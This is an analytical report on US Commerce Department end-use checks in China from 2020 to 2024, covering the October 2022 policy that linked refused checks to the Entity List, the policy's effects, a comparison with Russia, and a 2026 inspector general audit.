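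Worsening relations could explain why that consent was missing. In 2004 the United States had presented end-use visits as a route to more high-technology trade. By 2020 it had put Huawei on the Entity List and was restricting much of that trade, so Beijing had less to gain from letting inspectors in. In July 2020 each government closed one of the other's consulates. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. Axelrod and Kurland described what China did without giving a motive, and MOFCOM did not present refused checks as retaliation when it publicly objected to the listings. Relations were also no better in late 2022, when the visits resumed.

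The remaining explanation is legal. Between 2018 and 2021 China adopted several measures that restrict cooperation with foreign authorities:

- The International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law of October 2018 bars people and organizations in China from giving evidence or assistance in foreign criminal cases without official approval.
- The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, forbids sending information about export controls abroad if this could endanger China's national security.
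- Blocking rules that MOFCOM issued in January 2021 allow the government to forbid compliance with certain foreign laws that reach into China's dealings with other countries.
- The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, requires official approval before anyone gives data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency.

A Chinese company that showed its records to a BIS officer without permission could plausibly have broken one of these laws, especially since an unfavorable check can lead to a criminal case. But end-use checks already went through MOFCOM. Three of the four measures allow cooperation that the authorities approve or do not forbid, and the Export Control Law bars only the sharing of information that endangers national security. The dates of the laws also fit the halt poorly. Officers were still making checks after the 2018 law, the other three measures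 took effect after the halt had begun, and all four were still in force when checks resumed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee mentions the blocking rules and a 2017 intelligence law, but as a reason to fear that companies may have to hand technology to the Chinese state. It does not connect them to the refused checks, and BIS officials cited no Chinese law when they described the halt.

The laws probably mattered more for companies that wanted to get off the list without a visit. BIS had suggested in 2013 that an exporter could inspect the buyer and report back, without going through MOFCOM. But by late 2021, a Chinese buyer who supplied records for such a report, knowing they would go to an American enforcement agency, was taking a legal risk at home and could need Chinese government approval.

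Most likely, the pandemic stopped the checks and Beijing then had little reason to resume them quickly. This is an inference from the timing, but it fits both when the halt began and how long it lasted better than any of the three explanations does alone.

### Who paid for a refusal

Before October 2022, BIS could respond to a refused check only by penalizing the buyer. As the WuXi Biologics case shows, a buyer could lose billions of dollars in market value. Suppliers might also stop selling to it even where sales remained legal, as Wolf had warned. The buyer could not schedule the visit that would clear its name and could only cooperate, complain and lobby its own government.

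MOFCOM lost very little by comparison. Trade with listed companies could continue, and in its rule for the February 2022 additions, BIS expected only a minimal increase in paperwork. The hundred or so listed parties made up a tiny part of the Chinese economy. There was also no deadline after which the consequences of a refusal would get worse, so a ministry that had accepted them in March could accept them again in September.

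The system also treated honest and dishonest buyers perversely. Suppose one factory has kept its American machine, another has passed an identical one to a military institute, and BIS asks to see both.

| | MOFCOM allows the check | MOFCOM does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Factory that kept the machine | Favorable result; no listing, or removal from the list | Possible place on the Unverified List |
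| Factory that diverted the machine | Unfavorable result; possible investigation and place on the Entity List | Possible place on the Unverified List |

Refusing an end-use check harms a factory that has followed export rules, because a visit would have cleared it, but protects one that has broken them, because being placed on the Unverified List is a mild outcome compared with being caught. A government that wanted to shield a particular buyer could therefore refuse the check with little consequence.

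Listing companies could still put indirect pressure on Beijing. WuXi Biologics was large and publicly traded, and its losses were in the news, so it had the motive and the influence to press for a visit. A small maker of optical parts on the same list would have had much less influence. Under the existing rules, BIS could increase the pressure on MOFCOM by adding more companies to the Unverified List, but it had no established next step against those already on it.

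## October 2022: companies made answerable for their government's refusal

Starting on October 7, 2022, BIS could propose a company on the Unverified List for the Entity List if the company's government would not allow an end-use check. A new rule provided the legal basis, and a memorandum by Matthew Axelrod, then the assistant secretary for export enforcement, set the deadlines.

### The new ground for listing

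Under section 744.11 of the Export Administration Regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could already seek an Entity List entry for a company whose own conduct obstructed a check. In October 2022, BIS added a ground that applies regardless of the company's conduct. It covers a company on the Unverified List whose host government shows a "sustained lack of cooperation" in scheduling and completing the check. BIS also wrote into the section that a company may pose a significant risk to US interests because of circumstances "outside of its own control".

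BIS called the change a clarification, but it departed from the reasoning BIS gave in 2013 for not putting such companies on the Entity List. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* points out that the regulations had never before explicitly tied a government's lack of cooperation to the Entity List.

BIS argued that checks reduce the risk of diversion. If BIS cannot carry them out promptly, it is less able to stop diversion or settle doubts about a buyer, so the buyer becomes a riskier recipient whatever its intentions. BIS added that a foreign government's "sustained and deliberate prevention" of a check is itself contrary to US interests. The word "deliberate" appears only in the explanation, however, and the binding text does not require BIS to show why a government failed to cooperate. The reason would have been hard to establish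 for China, where the pandemic, bad relations and new laws were all possible reasons.

The new ground also made it easier to build a case for listing a company. When a check is blocked, BIS can rely largely on its own record of unanswered requests, whereas a listing for diversion requires specific facts about what happened to the goods. The rule applies to any host government, not only China's. BIS issued it without inviting public comment, as US export control law allows.

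### Sixty days, then sixty more

The deadlines are in Axelrod's memorandum to his enforcement staff, not in the rule itself. Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping Semiconductor Export Controls on China* (2022) gives the fullest account of the memorandum's terms. If a check has not taken place within 60 days of BIS's request, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If the government still prevents the check for another 60 days after the listing, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

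Suppose BIS asks to visit a Chinese factory on March 1, 2023, MOFCOM never schedules the visit, and BIS takes 15 days to complete the first listing:

| Date | Days since request | What happens | Automatic under the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 30 | 60 | BIS starts the Unverified List process | Yes |
| May 15 | 75 | BIS adds the factory to the Unverified List, and the second period begins | No, BIS decides |
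| July 14 | 135 | BIS proposes the factory for the Entity List | Yes |
| By August 13 | 165 | The End-User Review Committee votes | No, a majority must agree |

The last date assumes that the committee's chair circulates the proposal at once and that the members do not agree to postpone the vote. If BIS had listed the factory on April 30, the Entity List process would have begun after 120 days. Akin Gump's lawyers warned that a company on neither list could face the Entity List process in little more than four months.

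Only the start of each process is automatic. BIS controls the Unverified List, but the interagency committee still has to approve every Entity List addition, as BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) confirms. Axelrod could therefore promise to propose an addition, but not that the committee would approve it. BIS may also extend a deadline if extenuating circumstances, presumably including a citywide lockdown, explain the government's failure to arrange a check. Axelrod expected such cases to be "rare", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List*.

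The first listing could hurt a company more than the three legal effects of the Unverified List suggest. Axelrod (2022), in *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery*, told an export control conference that BIS would stop processing licenses for a listed company until it had completed a successful check, and would require a pre-license check for every later application. Because MOFCOM also arranges pre-license checks, a listed Chinese company that needed a licensed machine, or a part that used to ship under a license exception, might have to wait until the ministry allowed a visit.

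MOFCOM also had a reason to act before the second period ended, because the Entity List is harder to get off than the Unverified List. BIS can remove a company from the Unverified List on its own. Once the committee has added the company to the Entity List, removal takes a unanimous vote, and the memorandum commits BIS only to starting that process.

The deadlines required speed as well as access. Visits in China had sometimes taken place more than 100 days after the request, and a wait that long would now trigger the first listing process. But the policy did not address advance notice, so a buyer could still have up to 60 days to bring a diverted server back.

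### The companies facing the December deadline

For parties already on the Unverified List, Axelrod started the second period immediately, so it ran from October 7 to December 6, 2022. The 31 Chinese parties that BIS added to the list on October 7 had the same deadline. Axelrod said in the November speech that 50 companies from earlier listings were also at risk.

American officers had made perhaps 80 checks a year in China before the halt. To clear all 81 parties in the two months before December 6, they would have had to complete about two checks every working day. Even if MOFCOM had agreed to every visit on October 8, BIS would probably have had to add staff or rely heavily on extensions.

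The 31 additions included three universities (one of them ShanghaiTech), research institutes for chemistry and mineral resources, several makers of lasers and optical parts, the engine maker Guangxi Yuchai, and the Wuhan Institute of Biological Products. The best known was Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a state-owned company and China's largest maker of NAND flash, the memory chips that store data in phones and computers.

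Lawyers at WSGR, an American firm, noted that Senators Marco Rubio and Mark Warner had lobbied BIS for years to put YMTC on the stricter Entity List over its links with the Chinese government and military. Under the new policy, BIS could propose YMTC for that list because of a missed check, without having to prove those links.

BIS did not publish its reasons for listing each party, so the Akin Gump lawyers could not tell which ones it had listed because of the Chinese government, and therefore which ones the second deadline covered. Edwards (2022), in *New BIS Policy Cracks Down on Uncooperative Foreign Governments*, raised the same problem. Axelrod's speech later gave a partial answer by treating all 31 new parties and 50 earlier ones as at risk. Fifty is well below the number of Chinese parties then on the list, which had passed 100 in February. BIS may have left out those whose checks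 had failed for other reasons, such as a wrong address.

In the same rule, BIS removed nine Chinese parties from the Unverified List, including the WuXi Biologics subsidiary in Wuxi, a turbine blade maker and the Hefei Institutes of Physical Science. Axelrod said each had undergone a successful check. BIS had listed seven of the nine only in February 2022, so their checks almost certainly took place between then and early October.

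The June 2022 visit to WuXi Biologics was therefore apparently one of several, which casts further doubt on Axelrod's account that checks halted until the policy changed. Unless American officials had privately warned MOFCOM about the new policy, the ministry had begun to allow checks before the new threat, and some of the later checks might have happened without that threat.

### When it pays a government to allow a check

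The policy aimed to make refusal more expensive for the host government. Its effect can be set out for a single company with four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the company goes on the Entity List if the government refuses the check.
- *V* is the trade lost if that happens.
- *C* is the cost the government puts on having foreign officials inspect a site on its territory.
- *D* is the loss the government expects from what the officials may find.

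A government that weighs only these things allows the check when

*pV* > *C* + *D*

The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for China.

| Situation | *p* | *V* | *pV* | *C* + *D* | Government's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal seldom leads to listing | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 30 | Refuse |
| Refusal usually leads to listing | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 30 | Allow |
| Other rules have already stopped most of the trade | 0.9 | 30 | 27 | 30 | Refuse |
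| The government knows the company diverted the goods | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 120 | Refuse |

Raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.9 between the first two rows turns refusal into consent, even though the company and the government's dislike of inspections stay the same. Consent becomes the better choice above 0.3, so the threat does not have to be certain. BIS could grant some extensions and lose some committee votes without making refusal worthwhile again.

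The rule and the memorandum both raised *p* because they gave BIS a stated ground for such a listing and publicly committed it to act by a set date. If December 6 had passed with no checks and no proposals, the next deadline would have been much less credible.

*V* depends on how much trade other rules still allow, and on October 7 BIS also restricted that trade. Its new controls on chips and chipmaking equipment set a presumption of denial for licenses to supply Chinese-owned factories that made certain advanced chips, including flash memory of 128 layers or more. The Entity List therefore threatened less additional trade for a company in YMTC's business than it would have a week earlier. A laser maker or a university chemistry department probably had more trade left to lose.

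The last row is the most troubling for enforcement. If a visit would expose diversion, the company would probably go on the Entity List anyway, so *D* alone is about 100. With *C* at 20, the loss from consent is 120, while the loss from refusal is only 100 even if listing is certain. The threat of listing can therefore secure visits to companies that have followed the rules, but not to a company whose government knows it has broken them.

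A high *p*, however, makes refusals more informative. When refusing has few consequences, a government may turn down every request, and BIS learns nothing about any particular buyer. When refusing has serious consequences, a government that refuses one visit while allowing others may be worried about what the officers would find. This is only a clue, because the government may also refuse a visit to protect a legitimate secret or because it wrongly suspects the company.

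The inequality also assumes that a company that passes a check will not be listed. Suppose the chance of listing is 0.9 after a refusal but still 0.7 after a clean visit, because officials have other complaints about the company. Consent then saves only 0.2 × 100, or 20, which is less than its cost of 30. YMTC could easily have faced this problem, since inspecting its American machines would not have settled the senators' concerns about its military links. The government put YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022. For less prominent companies, the nine removals gave some assurance that cooperating would be worthwhile. Axelrod told the conference that the Unverified List was "not an automatic pipeline to the Entity List".

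Putting 81 parties under one deadline probably strengthened the threat as well. Much of *C* comes from accepting foreign inspections in principle, which a government does more or less once, while the trade at stake grows with each company added. A ministry might let one optical parts maker lose that trade to make a point about sovereignty, but be less willing to let dozens of companies and research institutes lose it in the same month.

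This analysis leaves out the possibility that China would respond with its own restrictions. It also leaves out the sales American exporters lose whenever a customer goes on the Entity List. Those losses give BIS a reason to hesitate, and if MOFCOM expects BIS to hesitate, *p* is lower than the memorandum suggests.

### Whether a company should answer for its government

Under the policy, a company can agree to everything BIS asks and still be added to the Entity List. WSGR's lawyers reported that many Chinese companies had blamed government policy when they failed to complete checks, and the new policy applied whether or not they were right. Akin Gump's lawyers warned of "dire consequences" for other businesses that relied on a listed company as a supplier or customer.

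Axelrod answered that when a government blocks checks for a sustained period, the United States faces an "unacceptable risk" of misuse because it cannot verify the company's compliance. A sensor that ends up in a weapons program does the same damage whether the company or the ministry prevented the check, so on this view a listing is a precaution and does not imply guilt.

This is a good argument for withholding sensitive goods in future. No foreign company is entitled to an American machine, and a regulator that licenses sales on the condition that it can inspect the machines later may reasonably stop licensing them when it can't. But the argument does not fully explain the policy. If MOFCOM was blocking checks generally, every Chinese buyer's goods were equally hard to verify. Roughly 4,000 export licenses for China had been active in the preceding years, yet the December deadline covered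 81 parties.

The risk argument also does not justify the usual severity of an Entity List entry, which usually covers simple consumer goods as well as controlled ones. Uninspected hand tools pose little danger. The new ground for listing refers more modestly to "prior review" of exports, which may lead to license conditions or denial. If a company's only problem was its government's refusal to allow checks, the committee could therefore write a narrow entry that required licenses only for goods that could do serious harm.

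The choice of companies and the breadth of the penalty make more sense if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also wanted leverage over Beijing. BIS had said it wanted such leverage from the February 2022 additions. In *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023), it said the October policy had "enhanced our ability to facilitate end-use checks".

The case for such leverage depends on its results. Two of the nine parties removed in October had been on the Unverified List since April 2019, so the milder system could also leave a legitimate organization waiting for years. The harsher threat may serve such an organization better if it leads to a visit within two months. But if the ministry still refuses, the organization loses access to American goods because of a dispute between two governments, and the rule offers it no compensation.

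### The Chinese government's case

MOFCOM responded on October 10. Liu (2022), in *China harshly rebukes US' chip export controls*, reported that a ministry official welcomed the nine removals as a result of "joint efforts" and as evidence that cooperation could produce solutions that benefit companies in both countries. The official condemned the 31 additions and the new chip controls as "scientific and technological hegemony". Export Compliance Daily's *China Criticizes New US Export Controls* (2022) unofficially translates the phrase as "a typical practice of technological bullying". The ministry added that the measures also harmed American exporters.

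The reported statement concerned trade and fairness more than sovereignty. It did not explain why so many checks had not taken place, nor did it reject checks in principle. When BIS removed more Chinese parties that December, a ministry spokesperson said the two sides could address specific concerns through "communication on the basis of mutual respect", according to China Daily (2022). The ministry, then, saw a visit as something the two governments arranged as equals, which was inconsistent with an American deadline that carried a penalty.

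Beijing has since explained its legal objection more fully. In October 2025 MOFCOM accused the United States of using the Entity List to "impose long-arm jurisdiction", or apply American law to conduct in other countries. In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations against improper extraterritorial jurisdiction. They cover foreign enforcement actions as well as laws, according to White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* (2026).

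The regulations target measures that both "violate international law and the basic norms governing international relations" and harm China's "sovereignty, security and development interests" or the lawful rights of its citizens and organizations, according to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026). Officials must also consider whether the connection between the conduct and the foreign state is "appropriate", according to a translated report by Xinhua (2026).

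That last test is central to the dispute. A Chinese official could argue that once a Chinese company has bought a machine and installed it in China, Chinese law governs its use, and that the machine's American origin is too weak a connection to justify American supervision. The official could add that consent given to save 81 parties from a trade penalty is hardly free. An American official would reply that the buyer accepted the conditions when it bought the machine, and that the United States may decide what leaves its own territory.

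The American position is strongest on future exports. BIS did not claim a right to enter Chinese factories, and China could still refuse checks if it accepted the loss of trade. The Chinese objection is stronger for goods already sold, because the EAR continue to restrict what their owner may do with them inside China. It is stronger still for foreign-made products that the United States controls because they were made with American technology.

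China's own export controls now use a similar approach. The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024) provides for on-site verification of end users when MOFCOM reviews an export license. It also provides for cooperation with other countries under treaties or on the principle of "equality and reciprocity". In February 2026 MOFCOM (2026) put 20 Japanese entities, including the carmaker Subaru, on a watch list because it could not verify the end users or end uses of Chinese dual-use goods.

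Exporters may not use general licenses to supply those entities. For each individual license, they must submit a risk assessment and a written promise that the goods will not strengthen Japan's military, and the usual time limit for a decision does not apply. MOFCOM may remove an entity from the list after verifying it. These rules are very close to those of the American Unverified List, and they make it harder for Beijing to argue that an exporting state may not restrict buyers it cannot verify. They do not commit China to the further step that the United States took in October 2022, because MOFCOM did not attribute the failed verifications to the Japanese government.

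## October 2022 to 2024: checks resume

Within weeks of the October 2022 rule, Chinese companies were asking American officials to inspect them. Pan reported in *Tech war*, a South China Morning Post story from that November, that BIS staff at the US embassy in Beijing had suddenly become busy and that one of them was due to visit Wuhan that week. American officials had also held first talks with Naura, a leading maker of chipmaking equipment, because BIS had put one of its subsidiaries on the Unverified List on October 7. Pan's sources were anonymous, but their account fits BIS's decision in December to clear the Naura subsidiary and one of the three Wuhan organizations it had listed in October.

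The deadline for companies already on the list was December 6. That day Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of BIS, said at a Washington think tank that MOFCOM had shown a "change in attitude" and become "more forthcoming", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China*. Estevez would not say whether BIS had inspected any particular company. He said BIS had seen such changes before and that success would depend on how long this one lasted.

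### The rules of December 2022

Two new rules took effect on December 16. The first, the Federal Register's *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022), removed 26 Chinese parties from the Unverified List because BIS had verified them. The 26 included ShanghaiTech University, the engine maker Guangxi Yuchai and the Shanghai subsidiary of WuXi Biologics. The rule also moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List because their government had prevented checks.

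The second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022), put 36 entities on the Entity List, 35 of them in China, including the memory-chip maker YMTC. BIS cited the risk that YMTC would divert goods to companies already on the list, including Huawei and the surveillance-camera maker Hikvision. It said the listing was for "reasons not related to the prevention of an end-use check". BIS took YMTC off the Unverified List only because it does not keep a company on both lists, and it did not say whether an officer had ever visited YMTC.

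Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, which makes lithography machines, appeared in both rules. In the first, BIS cleared it along with the other 25 Chinese parties. In the second, the interagency committee added it to the Entity List for acquiring, or trying to acquire, American goods to support China's military modernization. *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022), the BIS press release for both rules, therefore gives a net total of 25 Chinese removals.

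BIS had therefore confirmed the company's "legitimacy and reliability" as a buyer on the same day the government listed it for helping the military. Both decisions can be right if the check established only that certain goods were where they should be, and the committee considered the company's other activities. In that case, a successful check proves much less than BIS's wording suggests. The case also gave MOFCOM mixed evidence about whether cooperating helped. Allowing the visit had not prevented Shanghai Micro Electronics from being listed, but the other 25 parties left the Unverified List that day without a new penalty.

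### Who left the list and who stayed

BIS cleared another 27 Chinese parties in August 2023, including Hunan University, Nanchang University and a food-control center in Dandong. It cleared four more that December, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Published 2023* (2023). The names in these rules also show what happened to the 31 parties that BIS had listed on October 7, 2022:

| Date of removal | Chinese parties cleared | Of these, listed on October 7, 2022 |
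|---|---|---|
| December 16, 2022 | 26 | 11 |
| August 22, 2023 | 27 | 11 |
| December 15, 2023 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 57 | 23 |

Of the other eight October parties, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved one, YMTC, to the Entity List. The remaining seven were still on the Unverified List in April 2025, according to the bureau's *Supplement No. 6 to Part 744* (2025). They included the Wuhan Institute of Biological Products and the Chongqing branch of GRG Metrology, a testing company whose Beijing branch BIS had cleared in 2023.

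Those seven are hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the policy. In *Statement of Kevin J. Kurland*, written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Kurland (2024) said that BIS had listed 31 Chinese parties "for failure to schedule timely end-use checks". (He dated the listings to 2023, almost certainly meaning the fiscal year, which began on October 1, 2022.) BIS should therefore have proposed adding to the Entity List any of the 31 still waiting for a check in December 2022, unless it extended the deadline. Perhaps it did extend the deadline, or lost a vote in the committee. Officers may also have visited some of the seven but failed to find the goods, which would keep a company on the Unverified List for a different reason.

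BIS was lenient on a larger scale too. At least 54 of the 81 Chinese parties facing the December 6 deadline were still on the Unverified List after the December rules, probably because BIS took into account the visits MOFCOM was arranging.

By the end of 2024, apparently no Chinese company had been added to the Entity List solely because its government refused a check. BIS expressly said that this was not why it added YMTC and Shanghai Micro Electronics. When Kurland described the policy's results 13 months later, the only companies he mentioned as having moved from the Unverified List to the Entity List were Russian.

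It is less clear why Small Leopard Electronics, a Hong Kong company on the Unverified List, was added to the Entity List in October 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not restate the reason when it removed the company from the Unverified List the following April. A government's refusal to allow a check is an unlikely explanation, because American officials did not have to announce visits in Hong Kong when GAO studied the checks in 2004. Small Leopard also shared two addresses with another listed company, which suggests that BIS had doubts about the business itself.

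### More than 130 checks in a year

According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, Axelrod told the Senate at the end of May 2023 that BIS had completed more than 90 checks in China since October 2022. In January 2024 Kurland put the total at more than 130. That figure covered "the year since the policy was announced", so it probably runs only to October 2023.

Both totals work out to about 11 checks a month. Before the halt, American officers had made perhaps 80 a year, or about seven a month, so BIS was now exceeding its old pace by more than half. Kurland also listed two export control officers in Beijing, although the 2004 agreement reportedly allowed only one full-time. Either MOFCOM had relaxed that term or the published accounts of it are wrong. Two officers sharing 130 checks a year would each make a little over one visit a week.

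BIS cleared 53 Chinese parties to leave the Unverified List between December 2022 and August 2023, so most of the 130 checks must have involved companies that were never on the list, repeat visits, or visits that did not clear the company. Neither Axelrod nor Kurland reported how many checks ended favorably or whether their counts included Hong Kong, which BIS now lists under China.

Meanwhile, BIS kept adding Chinese entities to the Unverified List. It added 13 in December 2023, eight in July 2024 (*The Unverified List; Additions and Removals*), and three that October (Bureau of Industry and Security 2024). Seven of the 13 from December 2023 were still listed in April 2025, well after the policy called for the next step if MOFCOM had prevented the check. BIS did not publish the reason for each listing, so these additions could reflect refusals by MOFCOM or companies that BIS could not find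 at their stated addresses.

### Talks in Beijing

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo visited China from August 27 to 30, 2023, less than a week after BIS announced the 27 removals. *27 Chinese entities off US list biz to grow*, in the state-run China Daily, covered the removals just before the trip. BIS may have delayed some of the removals to coincide with the visit, since its officers had completed more than 90 checks by May.

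During the visit, the two governments agreed to exchange information on export control enforcement. Axelrod led the American side, and the two sides held their first meeting on August 29. Raimondo told reporters that American officials had been "clear about how we expect end-use checks to happen and to be enabled", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Officials Talk Export Enforcement, End-Use Checks With China*. Chinese officials asked Raimondo to lift export restrictions on some advanced technologies, and she refused. China made no concrete promises.

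The new group gave BIS a regular place to complain about slow or refused visits. Neither government announced any change to the 2004 terms, which reportedly included a 180-day limit on requests.

In September 2024, Axelrod publicly praised China's cooperation. The Star's *Senior US official praises China’s cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* reported that Chinese authorities had been more helpful with checks "since the end of coronavirus lockdowns". This wording, which may be the reporter's rather than Axelrod's, dates the improvement from China's reopening, whereas BIS officials had usually dated it from their own policy.

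### Did the policy cause the change?

In August 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that the policy had "led directly to the scheduling of end-use checks in the PRC". BIS was judging its own work, but the order of events gives the claim some support.

China dropped most of its lockdown and mass-testing rules on December 7, 2022, and ended quarantine for arriving travelers a month later. By December 16, BIS had cleared 26 Chinese parties. It could not have arranged, carried out and reviewed that many checks in nine days, so most must have taken place while the pandemic rules were still in force. Travel within China was particularly difficult in November, when infections reached a record and many cities had restrictions.

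Eleven of the 26 parties provide the best evidence. BIS listed them on October 7 because it could not complete their checks, and within ten weeks it had completed them successfully, while the threat was new and China had not yet reopened. The other 15 are weaker evidence because some could have received their visits before October, as the nine parties that BIS cleared on October 7 almost certainly did.

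Pan's reporting suggests that pressure from affected companies contributed to this. Visits had often been denied or postponed earlier, with COVID-19 controls or conflicting schedules given as the reason. One of Pan's sources said that the 60-day limit and the link between the two lists had made affected companies much more anxious to find a solution. If COVID-19 controls had been the only obstacle, pressure from companies would probably have made little difference in November.

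The nine earlier removals weaken the claim that the policy restarted the checks, since MOFCOM was already allowing some visits in the summer of 2022. BIS's Kurland told the Senate that China had not allowed a check in over two years, but the bureau's August 2023 release described "lengthy scheduling delays" before the policy. If the release is more accurate, the policy sped up a recovery that had already begun.

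After December 2022, it is much harder to separate the effects of the policy from those of the reopening, because both would have made visits easier. The pace of checks offers only weak evidence. If all 26 parties cleared in December were visited after October 7, officers were completing at least 11 checks a month before the reopening, about the same as their average over the whole year. That would mean the reopening brought no obvious jump, but with only two officers in Beijing, BIS may already have been doing nearly as many checks as it could.

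Better relations are another possible cause, but probably not the main one. Presidents Biden and Xi met in Bali on November 14, 2022, and both governments wanted to calm tensions. Relations worsened again in early February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States and the US secretary of state postponed a trip to Beijing. If the 26 removals in December account for most of the earlier checks, BIS still completed more than 60 between mid-December and the end of May. MOFCOM would probably have cut back the visits if goodwill had been the main reason for them.

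The policy probably caused much of the rapid increase in late 2022, and the end of pandemic restrictions helped to sustain it. It is less certain which part of the policy mattered, because BIS never tried the parts separately. On the same day, BIS threatened to add companies to the Entity List, added 31 names to the Unverified List and set a deadline. Axelrod soon said that BIS would also stop processing licenses for listed companies until they passed a check. Any of these could have persuaded MOFCOM to act.

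### The same threat against Russia

The nine Russian parties that BIS moved in December 2022 were Alliance EG, the Far Eastern branch of the port company Rosmorport, Intercom, Nasosy Ampika, Nuclin, SDB IRE RAS, Security 2 Business Academy, Tavrida Microelectronics and VIP Technology. BIS's stated reason in the Federal Register rule was that the Russian government had prevented successful checks for 60 days or more. Any export to them under the EAR now needs a license, with applications reviewed under a policy of denial and no license exceptions available.

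The threat had no visible effect on Moscow. By January 2024, according to Kurland, BIS had moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List. (Two of them, Radiofizika and Voentelecom, had gone on the Entity List in June 2022, before the new policy, as the Bureau of Industry and Security noted when it tidied up the Unverified List in 2023.)

Russia had lifted most of its pandemic restrictions by the summer of 2022, so neither reopening nor the threat of the Entity List was enough to produce visits there. But Russia's situation was very different from China's. The United States had cut off much of its high-technology trade with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the policy of denial that BIS applied to the nine parties came from its existing Russia controls. A Russian ministry that allowed a check would have won back very little trade for the company,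 and it would have been admitting American enforcement officers while the United States was arming Ukraine.

Chinese companies could still buy a great deal from the United States in late 2022, and most of those that passed a check could expect to keep doing so. The contrast therefore fits the idea that a government gives in when it has enough trade to lose. It cannot prove that idea, because the two governments also differed in almost everything else that might affect whether they cooperated.

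By listing the nine Russian parties within ten days of the first deadline, BIS and the other agencies showed that they would carry out the threat promptly. Beijing could still doubt that Washington would treat Chinese companies the same way, because the Russian listings cost American exporters almost nothing, and listing dozens of Chinese laser makers, universities and engine factories would have lost them customers. Since MOFCOM was allowing visits, BIS did not have to show whether it would list them.

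### What the extra visits were worth

Critics had objected to the terms of the checks as well as their number. Coonen, the former Defense Department official, wanted a better agreement than the 2004 one, and the staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee wanted visits within 24 hours of a request. Neither happened. MOFCOM still had to agree to each visit, buyers could still get weeks of notice, and the reported 180-day limit apparently still applied.

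The number of checks was also still small. If roughly 4,000 licenses were active, as in the years before the halt, 130 checks would cover about 3 percent of them, even if each check concerned a different license. That is about double the committee's earlier estimate of less than 1.5 percent.

The way visits resumed may also have favored honest companies, since a company that asks the US embassy for an inspection is probably confident about what the officer will find. BIS cleared many optics firms, universities and testing laboratories. Those still on the list in April 2025 included the aircraft makers Changhe and Hongdu (listed since 2018), the aviation forging company Shaanxi Hongyuan (since 2019) and the aircraft engine maker AECC South (since February 2022). This is what one would expect if MOFCOM or the companies avoided visits to the sites with the closest ties to military aviation,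 but it is only suggestive, because BIS has not explained why it could not verify these four.

American officials mostly defended the checks as a way to gain access, which BIS had lacked. Estevez spoke of "better behavior" by the Chinese government, and Axelrod described the timely completion of checks as "a core principle of our export control system". They did not claim that officers could now monitor a machine throughout its life. Kurland presented checks as one tool among several, alongside intelligence, license reviews and criminal investigations. On this view, a visit can be useful without proving that diversion will never happen, because it can expose a company that does not exist or cannot produce its goods, and BIS can use the result when it reviews the next application.

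This is a reasonable defense of making the visits, which restored ordinary access to American goods for 56 of the 57 cleared parties. It does little to answer Coonen, who doubted that a scheduled visit could establish end use at all. The numbers of checks and removals cannot settle that question, because both come from visits that the buyer knew about in advance.

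## What the inspector general found in the records of checks

Most public totals of checks in China come from officials describing their own agency's work. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) gives a count that independent auditors took from the agency's files. It covers 642 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong that BIS approved in fiscal years 2020 to 2024 (October 2019 to September 2024).

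| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Verifications approved | Exports per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |
| Total | 9,349,553 | 642 | 14,600 |

The auditors described this coverage as less than 1 percent of exports a year. The actual figure was about 0.007 percent over the five years and 0.0125 percent in the year with the highest coverage.

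The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 913 post-shipment verifications worldwide in fiscal year 2020 and 910 in 2021, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Enforcement Measures See Big Jump*. The approvals for China and Hong Kong equaled about 9 percent of those totals. The figure fell to 6 percent in 2022, when BIS sent temporary officers to five other countries to look for goods bound for Russia, and rose to 16 percent in 2023.

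### Ninety-nine open files

BIS had left 99 of the 642 files open for months or years. In 23 cases, nobody had conducted the check. Those 23 cases covered $1.75 million of goods, an average of about $76,000 per case. BIS considered the goods sensitive for reasons such as weapons of mass destruction or a military buyer. The inspector general removed the types of goods from the public version at BIS's request.

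Officers had conducted most of the other 76 checks, but specialists had not rated the results and sent them to a supervisor within the five or ten days that BIS guidance allows. Half of the 76 files had been open for more than a year, and two for more than four years.

Some of these delays had consequences. In 13 cases with unfavorable or unverified results, the specialist had not added the Chinese parties to the internal watch list. In five cases, the specialist had not opened an investigative lead. BIS corrected the 13 cases after the auditors found them.

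The auditors did not publish the ratings of all 642 checks, so the share of bad results that BIS mishandled is unknown. If about a fifth of these checks went badly, as with BIS's Russia-related checks, there would have been about 125 bad results, and BIS would have failed to follow up on roughly one in ten of them.

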